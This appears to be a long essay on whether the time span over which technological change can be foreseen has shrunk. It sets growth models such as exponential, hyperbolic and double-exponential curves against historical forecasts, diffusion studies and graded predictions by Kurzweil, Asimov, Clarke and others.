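h = (ln R)/g

The horizon in this formula does not depend on the date. If R is 7.25, the horizon is 100 years in 1700, 2000 and 2026, because it is always the time technology takes to double 2.86 times.

On this relative measure, the process view's two claims contradict each other, because the horizon shrinks only if the growth rate rises, and under exponential growth that rate is constant. For the horizon to shrink from 100 years to five, the doubling time would have to fall from 35 years to 21 months.

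Kurzweil's figures for computing do show such a fall. By his count, the computing speed a dollar could buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. At those rates, 2.86 doublings take 8.6, 5.7 and 2.9 years. But computing is only one technology, and it has improved unusually fast.

In a talk that Knowledge at Wharton covered, the blogger Tim Urban proposed a half-joking measure of the horizon, the "Die Progress Unit", which is the number of years a person would have to travel forward to die of shock. George Washington, brought from 1750 to the present, might well die, but Leonardo da Vinci, brought from 1500 to 1750, probably would not. To die of shock in 1750, a person would have to be a hunter-gatherer from before the invention of farming. Urban takes the shrinking unit as a sign of exponential progress, but if shock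 depends on proportional change, exponential growth would keep the unit the same length. The same proportional change would have taken more than 10,000 years the first time and less than 300 the second, so the average growth rate would have risen roughly fortyfold.

The choice between the two measures is partly a choice of units. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the example of chess programs, which researchers usually rate by Elo score. On that scale, the programs have improved roughly in a straight line. But an Elo score is the logarithm of a player's strength, where the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of one beating the other. On the strength scale, the same progress is exponential, because each gain of 400 Elo points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten. Anyone who claims that foresight fails after a fixed amount of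 change therefore has to specify the scale used to measure that change.

### Growth that does shorten the horizon

Hyperbolic growth shortens the horizon even on the relative measure. If the level is a constant divided by the time left until an end date T, it reaches R times its present value when the time left has fallen to 1/R of what it was. The horizon is therefore:

h = (1 − 1/R)(T − t)

It falls by the same fraction of a year every year and reaches zero at T. One date is special after all.

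A small departure from exponential growth is enough to create an end date. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, studied this equation, starting from x = 1:

dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n)

An exponent of exactly 1 would give exponential growth. The roboticist Moravec was surprised that setting it to 2 produced a singularity. His solution for an exponent of 1 + 1/n, x = (n/(n − t))^n, shows that any exponent above 1 produces a singularity at time n, which comes later as the exponent approaches 1.

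The relative measure also works on Moravec's curves, though he did not apply them to foresight. Suppose growth in 1700 starts at the rate in the earlier example, and R is again 7.25. With an exponent of 1.1, each doubling raises the growth rate by only 7 percent, yet the end date is about 2205 and the horizon shrinks to 37 years by 2000. With an exponent of 1.01, the end date is about 6750, and the horizon in 2000 is still 93 years.

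The process view needs a curve on which the growth rate keeps rising but nothing becomes infinite. The double exponential, f(t) = e^(e^(kt)), is one, and its horizon on the relative measure is:

h = (1/k) ln(1 + (ln R)/e^(kt))

This formula has the same form as the one for a fixed amount of change, with ln R in place of D and e^(kt) in place of the level. This is because the logarithm of a double exponential is an ordinary exponential, and multiplying a quantity by R adds ln R to its logarithm. If the logarithm doubles every 35 years, the horizons are the same as those in the earlier table.

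Here are the three curves on the relative measure, with R chosen for each so that the horizon in 1700 is 100 years. The hyperbola ends in 2029, the date Korotayev found.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbola | Double exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1700 | 100 years | 100 years | 100 years |
| 1800 | 100 years | 70 years | 31 years |
| 1900 | 100 years | 39 years | 6 years |
| 2000 | 100 years | 9 years | 10 months |
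| 2026 | 100 years | 11 months | 6 months |

A very short horizon therefore does not mean that an end date is near. In 2026 the double exponential has a shorter horizon than the hyperbola, but in 2100 its horizon would still be about six weeks, 71 years after the hyperbola's end date. A doubling time can keep falling towards zero forever without reaching it, which people sometimes miss. Principia Cybernetica Web, for example, says that scientific knowledge doubles about every 15 years and that this period is falling, and it takes Vinge to be arguing that the period would reach zero in the near future.

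The process view works with a double exponential, but the curve is then no longer self-similar and the total growth is enormous. Between 1700 and 2000, the double exponential in the table multiplies technology by R about 61 times. If foresight fails when technology doubles (R = 2), technology in 2000 is about two billion billion times its 1700 level, compared with 380 times for the ordinary exponential in the first example.

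The horizon also shrinks under gentler curves. Ord considers a quantity that grows by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next, 30 percent the next, and so on. It grows as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite at a finite date. If we can foresee only one doubling ahead, the horizon is nearly three months at the end of the first month, about 20 days after ten months and two days after a hundred.

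Ord also gives a reason to expect growth without an end date. His argument concerns AI systems that help to build their successors, but it applies to any technology used to improve itself. Each round of improvement takes some time. Suppose the level starts at 1 and each round adds the square of the current level, giving 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and so on. If the improvement were continuous, as in Moravec's equation with an exponent of 2, the level would become infinite at time 1. If every round takes a year, the level is only 2 after one year, and although it then grows roughly as a double exponential, it is finite at every date. Ord proves that an end date requires the rounds to become shorter, quickly enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite time. He thinks this is very unlikely.

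He finds it plausible that the trips will shorten for a while and then reach a minimum. If each one still improves the technology by a fixed percentage, growth becomes exponential again, at a faster rate. The horizon on the relative measure would fall and then settle at a new constant length. If growth ended up ten times as fast, for example, a horizon of 100 years would become one of ten years. Foresight Institute's *Singularity or Bust* points out that a switch between two exponentials looks like faster-than-exponential growth while it is happening, so a few decades of shrinking horizons could be the result of such a switch and nothing more.

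If growth eventually levels off in an S-curve, the predictable horizon lengthens again. Once technology has passed 1/R of its ceiling, it can never again grow by a factor of R, so by this measure foresight no longer fails.

Even a real end date can mean less than it seems to. Ord gives the example of a machine rated by the average time between its mistakes. At 90 percent accuracy, it makes a mistake about once in ten tasks, and at 99.9 percent, about once in a thousand. When it stops making mistakes, the average time between them becomes infinite, but its accuracy has only risen to 100 percent. Someone who measured the horizon by the time between mistakes would find that it had shrunk to nothing on that day, even though there was nothing mysterious about what came after.

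### Which measure suits people?

The main argument for the relative measure is that people get used to change. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that "it is human nature to adapt to the changing pace". In the essay on The Technium, Kelly predicted that life over the next hundred years would seem "ordinary and not discontinuous" even as change sped up. He argued that no caveman sitting around a fire 100,000 years ago would have announced that they were all talking, because people living through a change like the arrival of language can't see it.

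People can get used to change without being able to foresee it, though. Kurzweil brought up adaptation to explain why people wrongly expect the current pace to continue. But on an exponential curve, the relative error from this mistake is the same for later forecasters, although the absolute error grows. If the doubling time is 35 years, someone who extends the present pace in a straight line will be wrong by a factor of two after about 85 years, whether they start in 1700 or in 2000.

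The sociologist Hartmut Rosa argues in *What Is Social Acceleration?* that faster technology does not by itself make people short of time. They run short when the amount they do grows faster than the speed at which they do it. If people travel three times as far at twice the speed, they spend 50% more time on the road, but if distance and speed both double, their travel time stays the same. Similarly, the predictable horizon may stay where it is if people's tools for learning and forecasting improve as fast as the world changes. Rosa thinks that modern societies do not keep pace, because they fill the time they save with more activity. He cites a 1975 survey of 2,406 Americans in which people who owned a washing machine spent four minutes more at home each day than people without one.

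The Independent's columnist worried instead about novelty. He wrote that hundreds of existing technologies can combine in millions or billions of ways, and nobody has time to consider them all. Thirty technologies already allow over a billion combinations, if each one can be either in or out. Ten more multiply that number by about a thousand, whether the list had 30 entries before or 3,000. If forecasters have to search through the combinations, the same number of new technologies should therefore be enough to make prediction fail at any date, which supports the absolute measure. This could also explain the double exponential, since the number of combinations grows double-exponentially when the number of technologies grows exponentially. However, almost all of the combinations are useless. Forecasters only have to foresee the few that people will build, and nobody knows how fast that number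 grows.

Kurzweil also had an argument for the absolute measure, though he used it to show that some dates matter more than others. In his reply to Kelly, he compared the early Arpanet, which grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, with the Internet ten years later, which grew from 10 million to 80 million. Both grew eightfold and look identical on a log scale, but the first increase interested only a few thousand scientists. The world's population had not grown a thousandfold between the two, so the later network touched a far larger share of people. This is a good reason to think that absolute size matters for a technology's consequences, but a weaker reason to think that size makes the future harder to predict, because anyone could have forecast the 80 million nodes by extending the earlier trend.

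Human learning speed is probably the best reason for using an absolute measure, because people do not learn eight times as fast when eight times as many new things arrive. Rosa writes of a "contraction of the present", an idea he takes from the philosopher Hermann Lübbe. The present here means the period in which past experience remains a reliable guide to what to expect, which is very close to the predictable horizon. Gros explains in *Phenomenological reflections on the disorienting effects of social acceleration* that it takes time to learn to use a new thing, and that people now replace things before they have got to know them.

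Lives and careers do not get shorter as the horizon shrinks. With a fixed amount of change and the numbers in the first table, the horizon drops below an 80-year life in 1724, a 40-year career in 1783, and a five-year training course in 1907. After 1907, a student starting the course could no longer foresee the world in which they would qualify. On the relative measure, the horizon stays longer than a lifetime throughout.

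*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises the same problem for whole societies. If AI drove a century of technological progress in a few years, people would face consequential, hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession, but might not be able to make them any faster than they do now. Kurzweil also thought unenhanced humans would fall behind, but he expected people to speed up their thinking with technology. Anyone who did would be closer to the relative measure.

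Most people are probably somewhere in between. WorkingNation's *Thomas Friedman* describes a graph that Astro Teller of Google X drew for the journalist Thomas Friedman, comparing human adaptation with technological change. Friedman concluded that technology is accelerating faster than people's ability to adapt, which still allows for some adaptation. The formula for a fixed amount of change can include that adaptation if D is allowed to grow. When D grows as fast as technology, the result is the relative measure, and when it grows more slowly, the horizon still shrinks, but less quickly. Suppose technology doubles every 35 years and the amount of change people can cope with doubles every 70. A horizon of 100 years in 1700 then becomes 61 years in 1800, 31 in 1900, 14 in 2000 and 11 in 2026.

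## How far ahead could people see in 1700, 1800 and 1900?

The calculations in the last section started from a horizon of 100 years in 1700, a figure taken from the column in The Independent. The column's main evidence for it is a story about a journey across the United States. The columnist, Chris Gulker, was a newspaper photographer who had moved into computing. According to his obituary in The Independent, *Chris Gulker*, he wrote about Silicon Valley for the paper from 1997 to 2003. The trade magazine Printing Impressions quoted the column under his name next to a remark from a 1999 trade show, so he probably wrote it between 1997 and 1999.

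### From San Francisco to Atlanta

Gulker had just travelled from his home near San Francisco to downtown Atlanta in eight hours, by car, jet, automated airport tram and underground train. He imagined asking people in 1700, 1800 and 1900 how someone would make the same trip a century later. A person in 1700 would have said by horse, and would have been right. A person in 1800 would probably have given the same answer, which Gulker calls a "likely and accurate prediction for 1900". A person in 1900 might have guessed a very fast train, but to get the whole trip right she would have had to foresee cars, jets and robots before the Wright brothers flew. Gulker concluded that by the 1990s nobody could reliably predict even a few years ahead.

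The answer for 1800, that a traveller in 1900 would go from San Francisco to Atlanta by horse, is wrong. The first railway across the American West opened in 1869, 31 years before the forecast's target date, and by 1900 a traveller could make the whole trip by train. Atlanta itself began in 1837 as the planned end of a railway line.

Gulker's estimate of about three months for the journey in the age of horses is also doubtful. He thought the trip would have taken that long throughout the previous thousand years, but horses had died out in North America around 10,000 years ago, and the Spanish only brought them back in the sixteenth century. Even with horses, travelers would have had to cover 28 miles every day to go roughly 2,500 miles in three months, with no roads for most of the way. Lewis and Clark, who set out from near St. Louis in 1804, took 18 months to reach the Pacific and six to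 return. Three months is still a reasonable lower limit. By 1900, the fastest trains took about three days from San Francisco to Chicago, and the rest of the trip took another day or two.

| Year | Means of travel | Journey time | Times faster than a century earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1700 | Foot or horse | At least 3 months | – |
| 1800 | Foot or horse | At least 3 months | 1 |
| 1900 | Train | 4 to 5 days | About 20 |
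| 2000 | Jet | 8 hours | About 13 |

On these figures, the journey time fell more in the nineteenth century than in the twentieth, both in days and as a proportion.

A crude measure of the horizon for this journey is how many years a forecast of no change in the way people travel would have stayed correct. The train replaced the horse in 1869. The first all-air passenger service between the coasts opened in 1930 and took 36 hours, with an overnight stop. Jets followed in 1959, and the trip has changed little since.

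| Forecast made in | Year it failed | Years it held |
|---|---|---|
| 1700 | 1869 | 169 |
| 1800 | 1869 | 69 |
| 1900 | 1930 | 30 |
| 1960 | Not yet | 66 so far |

The first three rows support Gulker's general story, even though he got the railway wrong. But the horizon does not shrink smoothly. It shortens by exactly 100 years between 1700 and 1800 because the same railway makes both forecasts wrong, then jumps from one year in 1868 to sixty in 1870. The last row contradicts his story. If Gulker had forecast in 1998 that people would still fly from San Francisco to Atlanta in 2026, he would have been right, although he might have missed the driverless taxis that now operate in both cities.

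He had other evidence for a horizon of a few years, mostly from the computer business. Manufacturers could not foresee their market over the 18 months or so that it took to design and sell a new machine, and *Wired* magazine kept revising its lists of what was "wired" and what was "tired". The manufacturers' difficulty is a real failure of foresight, though in one unusually fast industry, but the magazine's revisions may only show that journalists change their minds. In *Gulker Curve*, Gulker (1998) made fun of this habit. In March 1997 *Wired* had devoted an issue to "push", a technology for sending material to users without waiting for them to ask, and had told readers to kiss their browsers goodbye. By November push was on the "tired" list. A prediction that people would keep using browsers would have been right for decades.

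### What forecasters really wrote

Gulker invented both his forecasters and their answers. Real writers of the period left descriptions of the future that readers can now check. In *The Reign of George VI, a Fantasy of 1763*, Clarke traces popular fiction about the future back to the eighteenth century.

In 1733 the Irish clergyman Samuel Madden published *Memoirs of the Twentieth Century*, a set of fictional letters from future diplomats. The first, from Constantinople, is dated 3 November 1997, so Madden was describing the years in which Gulker wrote. According to Boston 1775's *Rev. Samuel Madden, the Lover of His Country* (2025), the pope of the 1990s owns vast lands in Africa, Paraguay and China and dominates the weak governments of France, Spain and the Holy Roman Empire, while Britain stands firm under the House of Hanover. Madden was right that Britain would still have a Protestant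 monarch, and the monarch in 1997 was descended from the Hanoverians. He was wrong about the pope and about the Holy Roman Empire, which ended in 1806, and he gave his characters only the technology of 1733.

Madden was also writing satire, and he may have cared more about the Jesuits of his own day than about the 1990s. But the world he described was changing. *Futuristic Fiction, Utopia, and Satire in the Age of the Enlightenment* (2024), a book about the novel, finds in it an "acceleration of history", which Madden attributed to growing connections between distant parts of the world. The idea that history is speeding up is therefore older than most of the machines people now cite as evidence for it, since Madden wrote 36 years before James Watt patented his steam engine.

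*The Reign of George VI*, published anonymously in London in 1763, describes the years 1900 to 1925. Some of its details seem uncannily close to real events. The king wins his greatest victory in May 1918, and Futility Closet's *A Look Ahead* (2012) points out that Germany's real Spring Offensive was under way at the time. According to Marginal Revolution's *That was then, that was then* (2026), the book's war ends with a peace that Britain imposes in Paris in 1920. The real peace conference met in Paris in 1919 and 1920. There was also a real George VI, though he came to the throne in 1936.

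These matches are probably coincidences, because the events around them are so different. The battle of 1918 takes place outside Vienna, against a Russian army that outnumbers the British two to one, by about 60,000 men, so George has roughly 60,000. That was a large army in 1763, but the armies of 1918 had millions of soldiers. The king also commands in person. The author had Russia conquering much of northern Europe, and was right that it would be a great power, but he kept the weapons and style of war of his own century.

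The book's worst mistake is to keep the American colonies loyal into the twentieth century, as Boston 1775's *Never made the least attempt to shake off the authority of Great-Britain* (2025) recounts. The real colonists began their revolt in 1775, twelve years after the book was published. Audiobook Media's *The Reign of George VI, A Forecast Written in the Year 1763* (2021) notes that the book also leaves out the French Revolution, which began 14 years after the American one. Its author's predictions about who would govern whom held for about a dozen years, at a time when Gulker thought people could see a century ahead.

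Louis-Sébastien Mercier, a French writer, made nearly the opposite mistake about time. In his novel *L'An 2440* (1771), a man falls asleep in the Paris of Louis XV and wakes almost seven centuries later. The Bastille is gone and slavery has ended, but a modest, philosophical king still reigns, and Parisians have given up coffee, tea and tobacco. A crowd stormed the real Bastille 18 years after the book came out, and demolition began at once. France abolished slavery permanently in 1848. Mercier foresaw the direction of both changes, but set them in a world centuries after they actually happened. His predictions about the king and coffee have been wrong so far, though they could still come true by 2440. He imagined reformed law and religion, but his citizens still travel on foot or by horse, and wives remain subject to their husbands.

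A defender of Gulker could reply that he was talking about technology, and that wars and revolutions were always hard to predict. *Faster Than Life* makes this more careful claim, arguing that for five thousand years people could expect famines, plagues and invasions, without knowing when they would come, and could also expect these events to leave their tools mostly unchanged. That seems right for most places. The long horizon of 1700 therefore applied to tools, and people had it because tools changed slowly. Madden did not need to know any engineering to get the transport of 1800 roughly right.

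By 1900, forecasters knew they could no longer assume that tools would stay the same. The journalist John Elfreth Watkins asked experts at leading American institutions what would happen in their fields by 2001. He published their answers in Ladies' Home Journal (1900), with a warning that they would seem "strange, almost impossible". Many of the predictions were good. Colour photographs would be sent from any distance, and wireless telephones would let a man in the middle of the Atlantic talk to his wife in Chicago. Screens would show American audiences distant events as they happened, with sound. Cars would replace horses, and refrigerated transport would bring fruit from the southern hemisphere in winter.

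Other answers were badly wrong. Watkins predicted that the letters C, X and Q would disappear from everyday English, mosquitoes would be practically extinct, and pneumatic tubes would deliver shopping to every home. He expected too much change in strawberries, which he thought would be as large as apples, and too little in lifespan. He predicted that Americans would live 50 years instead of 35, but life expectancy in 2000 was about 77.

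Watkins also forecast a trip much like Gulker's. He wrote that express trains would run at 150 miles an hour and take "a day and a night" from New York to San Francisco. At that average speed, San Francisco to Atlanta would take around 20 hours. He expected air-ships to exist but not to compete successfully with trains and ships for passengers, which is almost exactly the mistake that Gulker imagined a person in 1900 making. Someone in 1800 who expected horses in 1900 would also have been wrong about the vehicle, but their journey time would have been wrong by a factor of about 20, while Watkins's was wrong by a factor of only two or three.

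This comparison probably overstates how much better people could see ahead in 1900. Watkins had experts to consult and set out to make predictions, whereas the eighteenth-century books were satire, political argument and utopia. People also remember him because he did well. The Saturday Evening Post (2011), which singled him out as a forecaster worth remembering, observes that most predictions are soon forgotten. A fair test would need a large collection of forecasts from each century, chosen without knowing how they turned out.

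### How much warning an invention gives

Most of Watkins's successful predictions involved inventions that already existed in 1900, such as the telephone, electric power and the car. He noted that people were already telegraphing photographs over short distances. The aeroplane did not exist yet. If forecasters rely mostly on inventions that exist but have not yet spread, then the time inventions take to spread roughly measures how much warning people get.

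In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2008) estimated adoption lags, the number of years between a technology's invention and its adoption in a given country. They studied 15 technologies, ranging from steamships and railways to mobile phones and the internet, in 166 countries, with data from 1820 to 2003.

Records of the first use are often missing, so they estimated adoption dates from the shape of the growth curve. In their model, after allowing for a country's income, the use of a new technology rises steeply at first and then more gently. If the curve is still flattening quickly, the country must have started recently. For steam and motor ships, whose invention they date to an American patent of 1788, they estimate adoption in 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. They had enough data for 1,278 country-technology pairs,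 and kept the 836 estimates that were plausible and precise.

The average lag was 47 years, and the median was 35. In the version that Comin and Hobijn published in 2010, the average is 45. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half of the countries, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. On average, the lag was 4.3 years shorter for a technology invented ten years later. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so it began long before digital technology. Comin and Hobijn remarked that lags could not keep shrinking forever. At 4.3 years per decade, an average lag of a century would fall to zero in about 230 years.

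Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the work to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years. They measured the decline as a percentage, which avoids a date at which the lag reaches zero. For the world as a whole, the lag fell by about 1.1 percent for each later year of invention, so it halved roughly every 62 years. In the 17 advanced economies it fell more slowly, by about 0.7 percent. Their equations imply these typical lags:

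| Year of invention | All countries | Advanced economies |
|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 77 years | 39 years |
| 1900 | 32 years | 23 years |
| 2000 | 11 years | 12 years |

(The two columns come from separate fits, so the small reversal in the last row means little.)

This is the best evidence here that the horizon for technology has shrunk. The fall is much smaller than the one given by the formula for a fixed amount of change, which was from a century to ten months. It is smaller still in rich countries, where Gulker and most of his readers lived.

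Even so, the figures probably exaggerate the fall. Fink and colleagues date 3G mobile networks from 2001, when a Japanese company launched them to the public, but they date ships from an early patent, long before steamships were common. The data also end in 2023, so the newest technologies can only show short lags. A country that takes 40 years to adopt something invented in 2009 cannot yet appear in the results. And some fairly recent inventions have spread slowly, giving anyone who followed them decades of warning. The average lag is 56 years for solar power, which the study dates to 1954, and 37 years for electric cars, which it dates to a 1973 prototype.

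A technology's arrival in a country is also different from its common use. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon technologies arrived, but falling further behind in how widely people used them. A technology can therefore arrive quickly and still leave most people's lives much the same for a long time. Adoption lags also can't help anyone foresee a technology that nobody has invented. Watkins was writing three years before the first powered flight, so it may have been reasonable for his experts to favor trains.

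### The visitor from 1750

The "Die Progress Unit" mentioned earlier comes from *The artificial intelligence revolution* (Urban, 2015), an essay that has probably persuaded more people than any of this data. Urban asks readers to imagine bringing a man from 1750, when "all transportation ran on hay" (as reprinted by Gizmodo Australia), to 2015. He thinks the man might die from the shock of seeing cars on a highway, talking to people who had been across the ocean that morning, and hearing a concert from 50 years earlier.

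*The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* describes a hunter-gatherer from about 12,000 BC who would be as shocked by 1750 as someone from 1750 would be by today. To shock someone that much with his own time, the hunter-gatherer would need a visitor from more than 100,000 years earlier, before fire and language, because one from 24,000 BC would hardly notice a difference. Moving forward in time, each interval is therefore much shorter than the one before.

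Something a little like this experiment happened in 1911, when a man known as Ishi, the last of the Yahi people, walked out of the hills of northern California. He had spent most of his life hiding there with a few relatives, hunting and gathering. He then lived in a San Francisco museum until he died of tuberculosis in 1916. In *Ishi in Two Worlds* (1961), Theodora Kroeber reports that the crowds impressed him more than the tall buildings did. One man's reactions do not prove much, and he had already seen trains from a distance, but he adjusted well enough to make Urban's guesses about fatal shock look doubtful.

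The bigger difficulty is that Urban measures surprise, and people can be surprised by something that was predicted. His visitor never makes a forecast, and he skips all the years in which he could have learned what was coming. A reader of Watkins's article who travelled from 1900 to 2000 and found a television showing a live war would probably have been astonished, although she had read an accurate description of it. An unforeseen event can also be unsurprising. *The Reign of George VI* did not predict the American Revolution, but a reader from 1763 who arrived in 1783 would have understood it at once, because people had known about rebellions for thousands of years.

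Urban's shrinking steps are therefore evidence that the amount of change per century has grown, but they do not show how far ahead a person in 1750 could have seen with the evidence then available. Most people now consider that question in hindsight, which makes successful predictions easy to overlook. The Saturday Evening Post notes that once a predicted marvel arrives, it seems "inevitable and obvious", and the forecaster gets no credit. Someone who compares 1900 with 2000 remembers the jet as a surprise and forgets that Watkins correctly predicted the wireless telephone.

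### Why choose a journey?

If Gulker had asked who would govern the same two places, he would have found the predictable horizon growing rather than shrinking. In 1700, the Ohlone people lived around San Francisco Bay, and the site of Atlanta lay in the lands of the Creek and Cherokee. Nobody then could have foreseen that by 1800 the bay would have a Spanish mission and a new republic, the United States, would claim the site of Atlanta. Few people in 1800 would have expected the United States to hold both places by 1900. But someone in 1900 who expected it still to hold both in 2000 would have been right.

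The result for diet is less dramatic. Someone in 1900 who expected Americans in 2000 to live largely on wheat, maize, meat and milk would have been fairly accurate, and more accurate than Watkins's experts were about fruit. Watkins correctly foresaw a large trade in ready-cooked meals, but he also thought that having a cook or buying one's own food would become an extravagance, and that customers would send the dirty dishes back to the seller for washing.

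Law has long been harder to foresee. In 1800 a Georgian who expected slavery to survive for another century would have been wrong after 65 years. In 1900 Watkins did not mention voting rights for American women, who gained a constitutional right to vote within 20 years. He had asked specialists to describe progress in their own fields, which is a good way to learn about technologies such as guns and telephones, but he seems not to have asked anyone about marriage or voting.

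Family life changed a great deal before any of these forecasts came due. American women had an average of about seven children in 1800, fewer than four in 1900 and about two in 2000. In Watkins's forecast, the husband on the ship can telephone his wife in Chicago, who is "sitting in her boudoir", and schoolchildren study etiquette and housekeeping. By 2000, the wife could easily have been the one travelling, as about 60 percent of American women over 16 were in the labour force.

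## Is the future harder to predict now than it was?

If the predictable horizon is shrinking, forecasts for 10 or 30 years ahead should be less accurate now than they were in 1900. One way to check is to grade old predictions, and several people have done so. But almost all of them graded a single period or forecaster, and no two used quite the same rules.

### Grading the futurists

In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 innovations as very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), eight experts from industry and universities rated each forecast from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. About 45 percent met this threshold, according to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*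 (Muehlhauser, 2016). The experts gave their best ratings to cheap worldwide communication, computers throughout business and satellite broadcasts to homes, and their worst to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the forecasts, and Muehlhauser concludes that they were hugely overconfident. Overconfidence is a separate fault from being unable to predict the future, because a less confident forecaster could have written the same list and got the same 45 percent right.

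Earlier generations did about as well. In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) compared predictions by Americans of that period with what happened, and found that less than half had come true or were coming true. His forecasters had an easier test, because their predictions had roughly 36 to 86 years to come true, against 33 for Kahn and Wiener's, and Wise gave credit for changes that were still under way. This comparison shows no sign that forecasting had got worse by 1967, though nobody knows whether the two sets of predictions were equally hard.

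Wise also found that predictions of no change were as accurate as predictions of change. People in 1700 could safely assume that tools would stay the same, but by 1890 that assumption apparently gave forecasters no advantage.

Albright sorted Kahn and Wiener's forecasts into nine fields. About 80 percent of the forecasts on computers and communication were right, compared with fewer than half in every other field. This is the opposite of what we would expect if fast change made the future harder to predict, since computing changed faster than anything else on the list. Albright attributed the result to decades of steady trends in computing, which forecasters could extend.

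In the other fields, Kahn and Wiener mostly expected too much. They thought people would live in undersea colonies and light large areas at night with artificial moons. Acceleration can't explain these mistakes, because it should make things arrive sooner than forecasters expect. But grading a list of predictions only reveals the ones that failed, not the changes the forecaster never mentioned, and those omissions would most worry someone who believes in a shrinking horizon.

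### Three novelists and Ray Kurzweil

Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, wanted to grade people who had not become famous for being right. He asked Arb Research, a small consultancy, to score the non-fiction of three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. The researchers searched about a third of it for predictions, had contractors help with the scoring, and rated each prediction for difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). Karnofsky then counted the ones that looked at least 30 years ahead:

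| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Right, leaving out the ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% |

Asimov wrote in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use the screens of their phones to study documents and read books. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke predicted in 1949 that robot explorers would be "dotted all over Mars" by about 1983. Heinlein made 17 difficult predictions with a clear result, and one came true.

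Karnofsky calls the first record in the table impressive, the second solid and the third bad, and thinks forecasters who try harder should beat them. *Scoring the Big 3’s predictive performance* (Leech, 2022) gives Arb's own verdict that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

Counting every ambiguous case as wrong lowers Asimov's accuracy to 35 percent, Clarke's to 40 and Heinlein's to 28. Some of the predictions graded as right are also doubtful. One is a string of questions about whether computers would spoil professional sport, which no outcome could have proved false. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb usually filled in the average for that writer.

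Strict grading matters even more with Kurzweil. In 1999 he published long lists of predictions for 2009 and 2019, and volunteers later graded both. Karnofsky summarizes the 2009 predictions as about half right. The volunteers marked 52 percent of the 2019 predictions plainly false, and judged almost three times as many wrong as right. The prediction they rated most accurate was that a human underclass would still exist. All five predictions that every volunteer marked false concerned virtual reality or three-dimensional images.

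Kurzweil puts his own accuracy at 86 percent. His business partner Peter Diamandis cited a list of Kurzweil's predictions to support that figure, but on a strict reading, only 4 of the 59 (7 percent) came true as written. Strict grading can also be unfair. A reader of *Assessing Kurzweil*, the report on the 2009 predictions, pointed out that graders who misunderstand a prediction will usually mark it false, because most things a person could predict don't happen.

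Many of Kurzweil's mistakes were about timing. Some readers think most of what he predicted for 2009 had come true by 2019. Other predictions came true for reasons he had not foreseen. He said that most teaching and meetings would be remote by 2019, which was false that year but true for part of 2020 because of the pandemic.

Across his two lists, accuracy fell from about half for predictions ten years ahead to about a quarter for those twenty years ahead. This gives a rough horizon for one forecaster in 1999. Showing whether horizons have shrunk would require comparing ten-year forecasts from 1999 with ten-year forecasts from other dates, and none of these gradings includes that comparison.

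Muehlhauser looked for better records in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) and was disappointed. Forecasts are often too vague to grade, and the facts needed to check even precise ones can be hard to find. The surviving forecasts are also no more representative than those from before 1914, since the researchers above mostly graded famous authors. Nobody seems to have taken a random sample of forecasts from each decade, all looking equally far ahead, and had them graded by people who didn't know the decade. The similar scores from 1890 to 1967 are therefore weak evidence against a shrinking horizon, and Kurzweil's poor score for 2019 is equally weak evidence for one.

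### How fast does a trend go wrong?

Albright's result for computing suggests a cleaner test, in which a formula makes the forecasts. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polyester and Japanese beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. The 13 they dropped include crude oil and nuclear power, so the costs of the remaining 53 probably follow a more regular pattern than technology costs in general.

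They started from a general form of Moore's law, in which a technology's cost falls by about the same percentage every year. Real costs wobble, and a forecaster has to decide what the wobbles mean. One option is to assume that the cost always returns to its old trend line. Farmer and Lafond assumed instead that each year starts from wherever the last one ended. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. If y is the logarithm of the cost, then:

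y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the average yearly change, which is negative when costs fall, and n(t) is that year's random shock. The cost does not tend to return to a trend line after a shock, so the shocks add up.

To make a forecast, they averaged the yearly changes over the last m years and assumed that costs would go on changing at that rate for τ more years. This can go wrong in two ways. First, τ new shocks arrive. If each has variance K², their sum has variance τK². Second, the estimated rate is slightly off. An average of m changes has variance K²/m, and the forecaster repeats the same mistake τ times, which gives a variance of τ²K²/m. Adding the two and dividing by K² gives the expected squared error:

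τ + τ²/m

(A further factor, (m − 1)/(m − 3), appears because K also has to be estimated. It doesn't depend on τ.)

| Years ahead (τ) | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error with 5 years of past changes | 1.2 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
| Squared error with 30 years of past changes | 1.03 | 5.8 | 13.3 | 33.3 |

The typical error is the square root of these numbers. With five years of history, a forecast for 20 years ahead is about nine times as far off as one for next year, but with 30 years of history it is less than six times.

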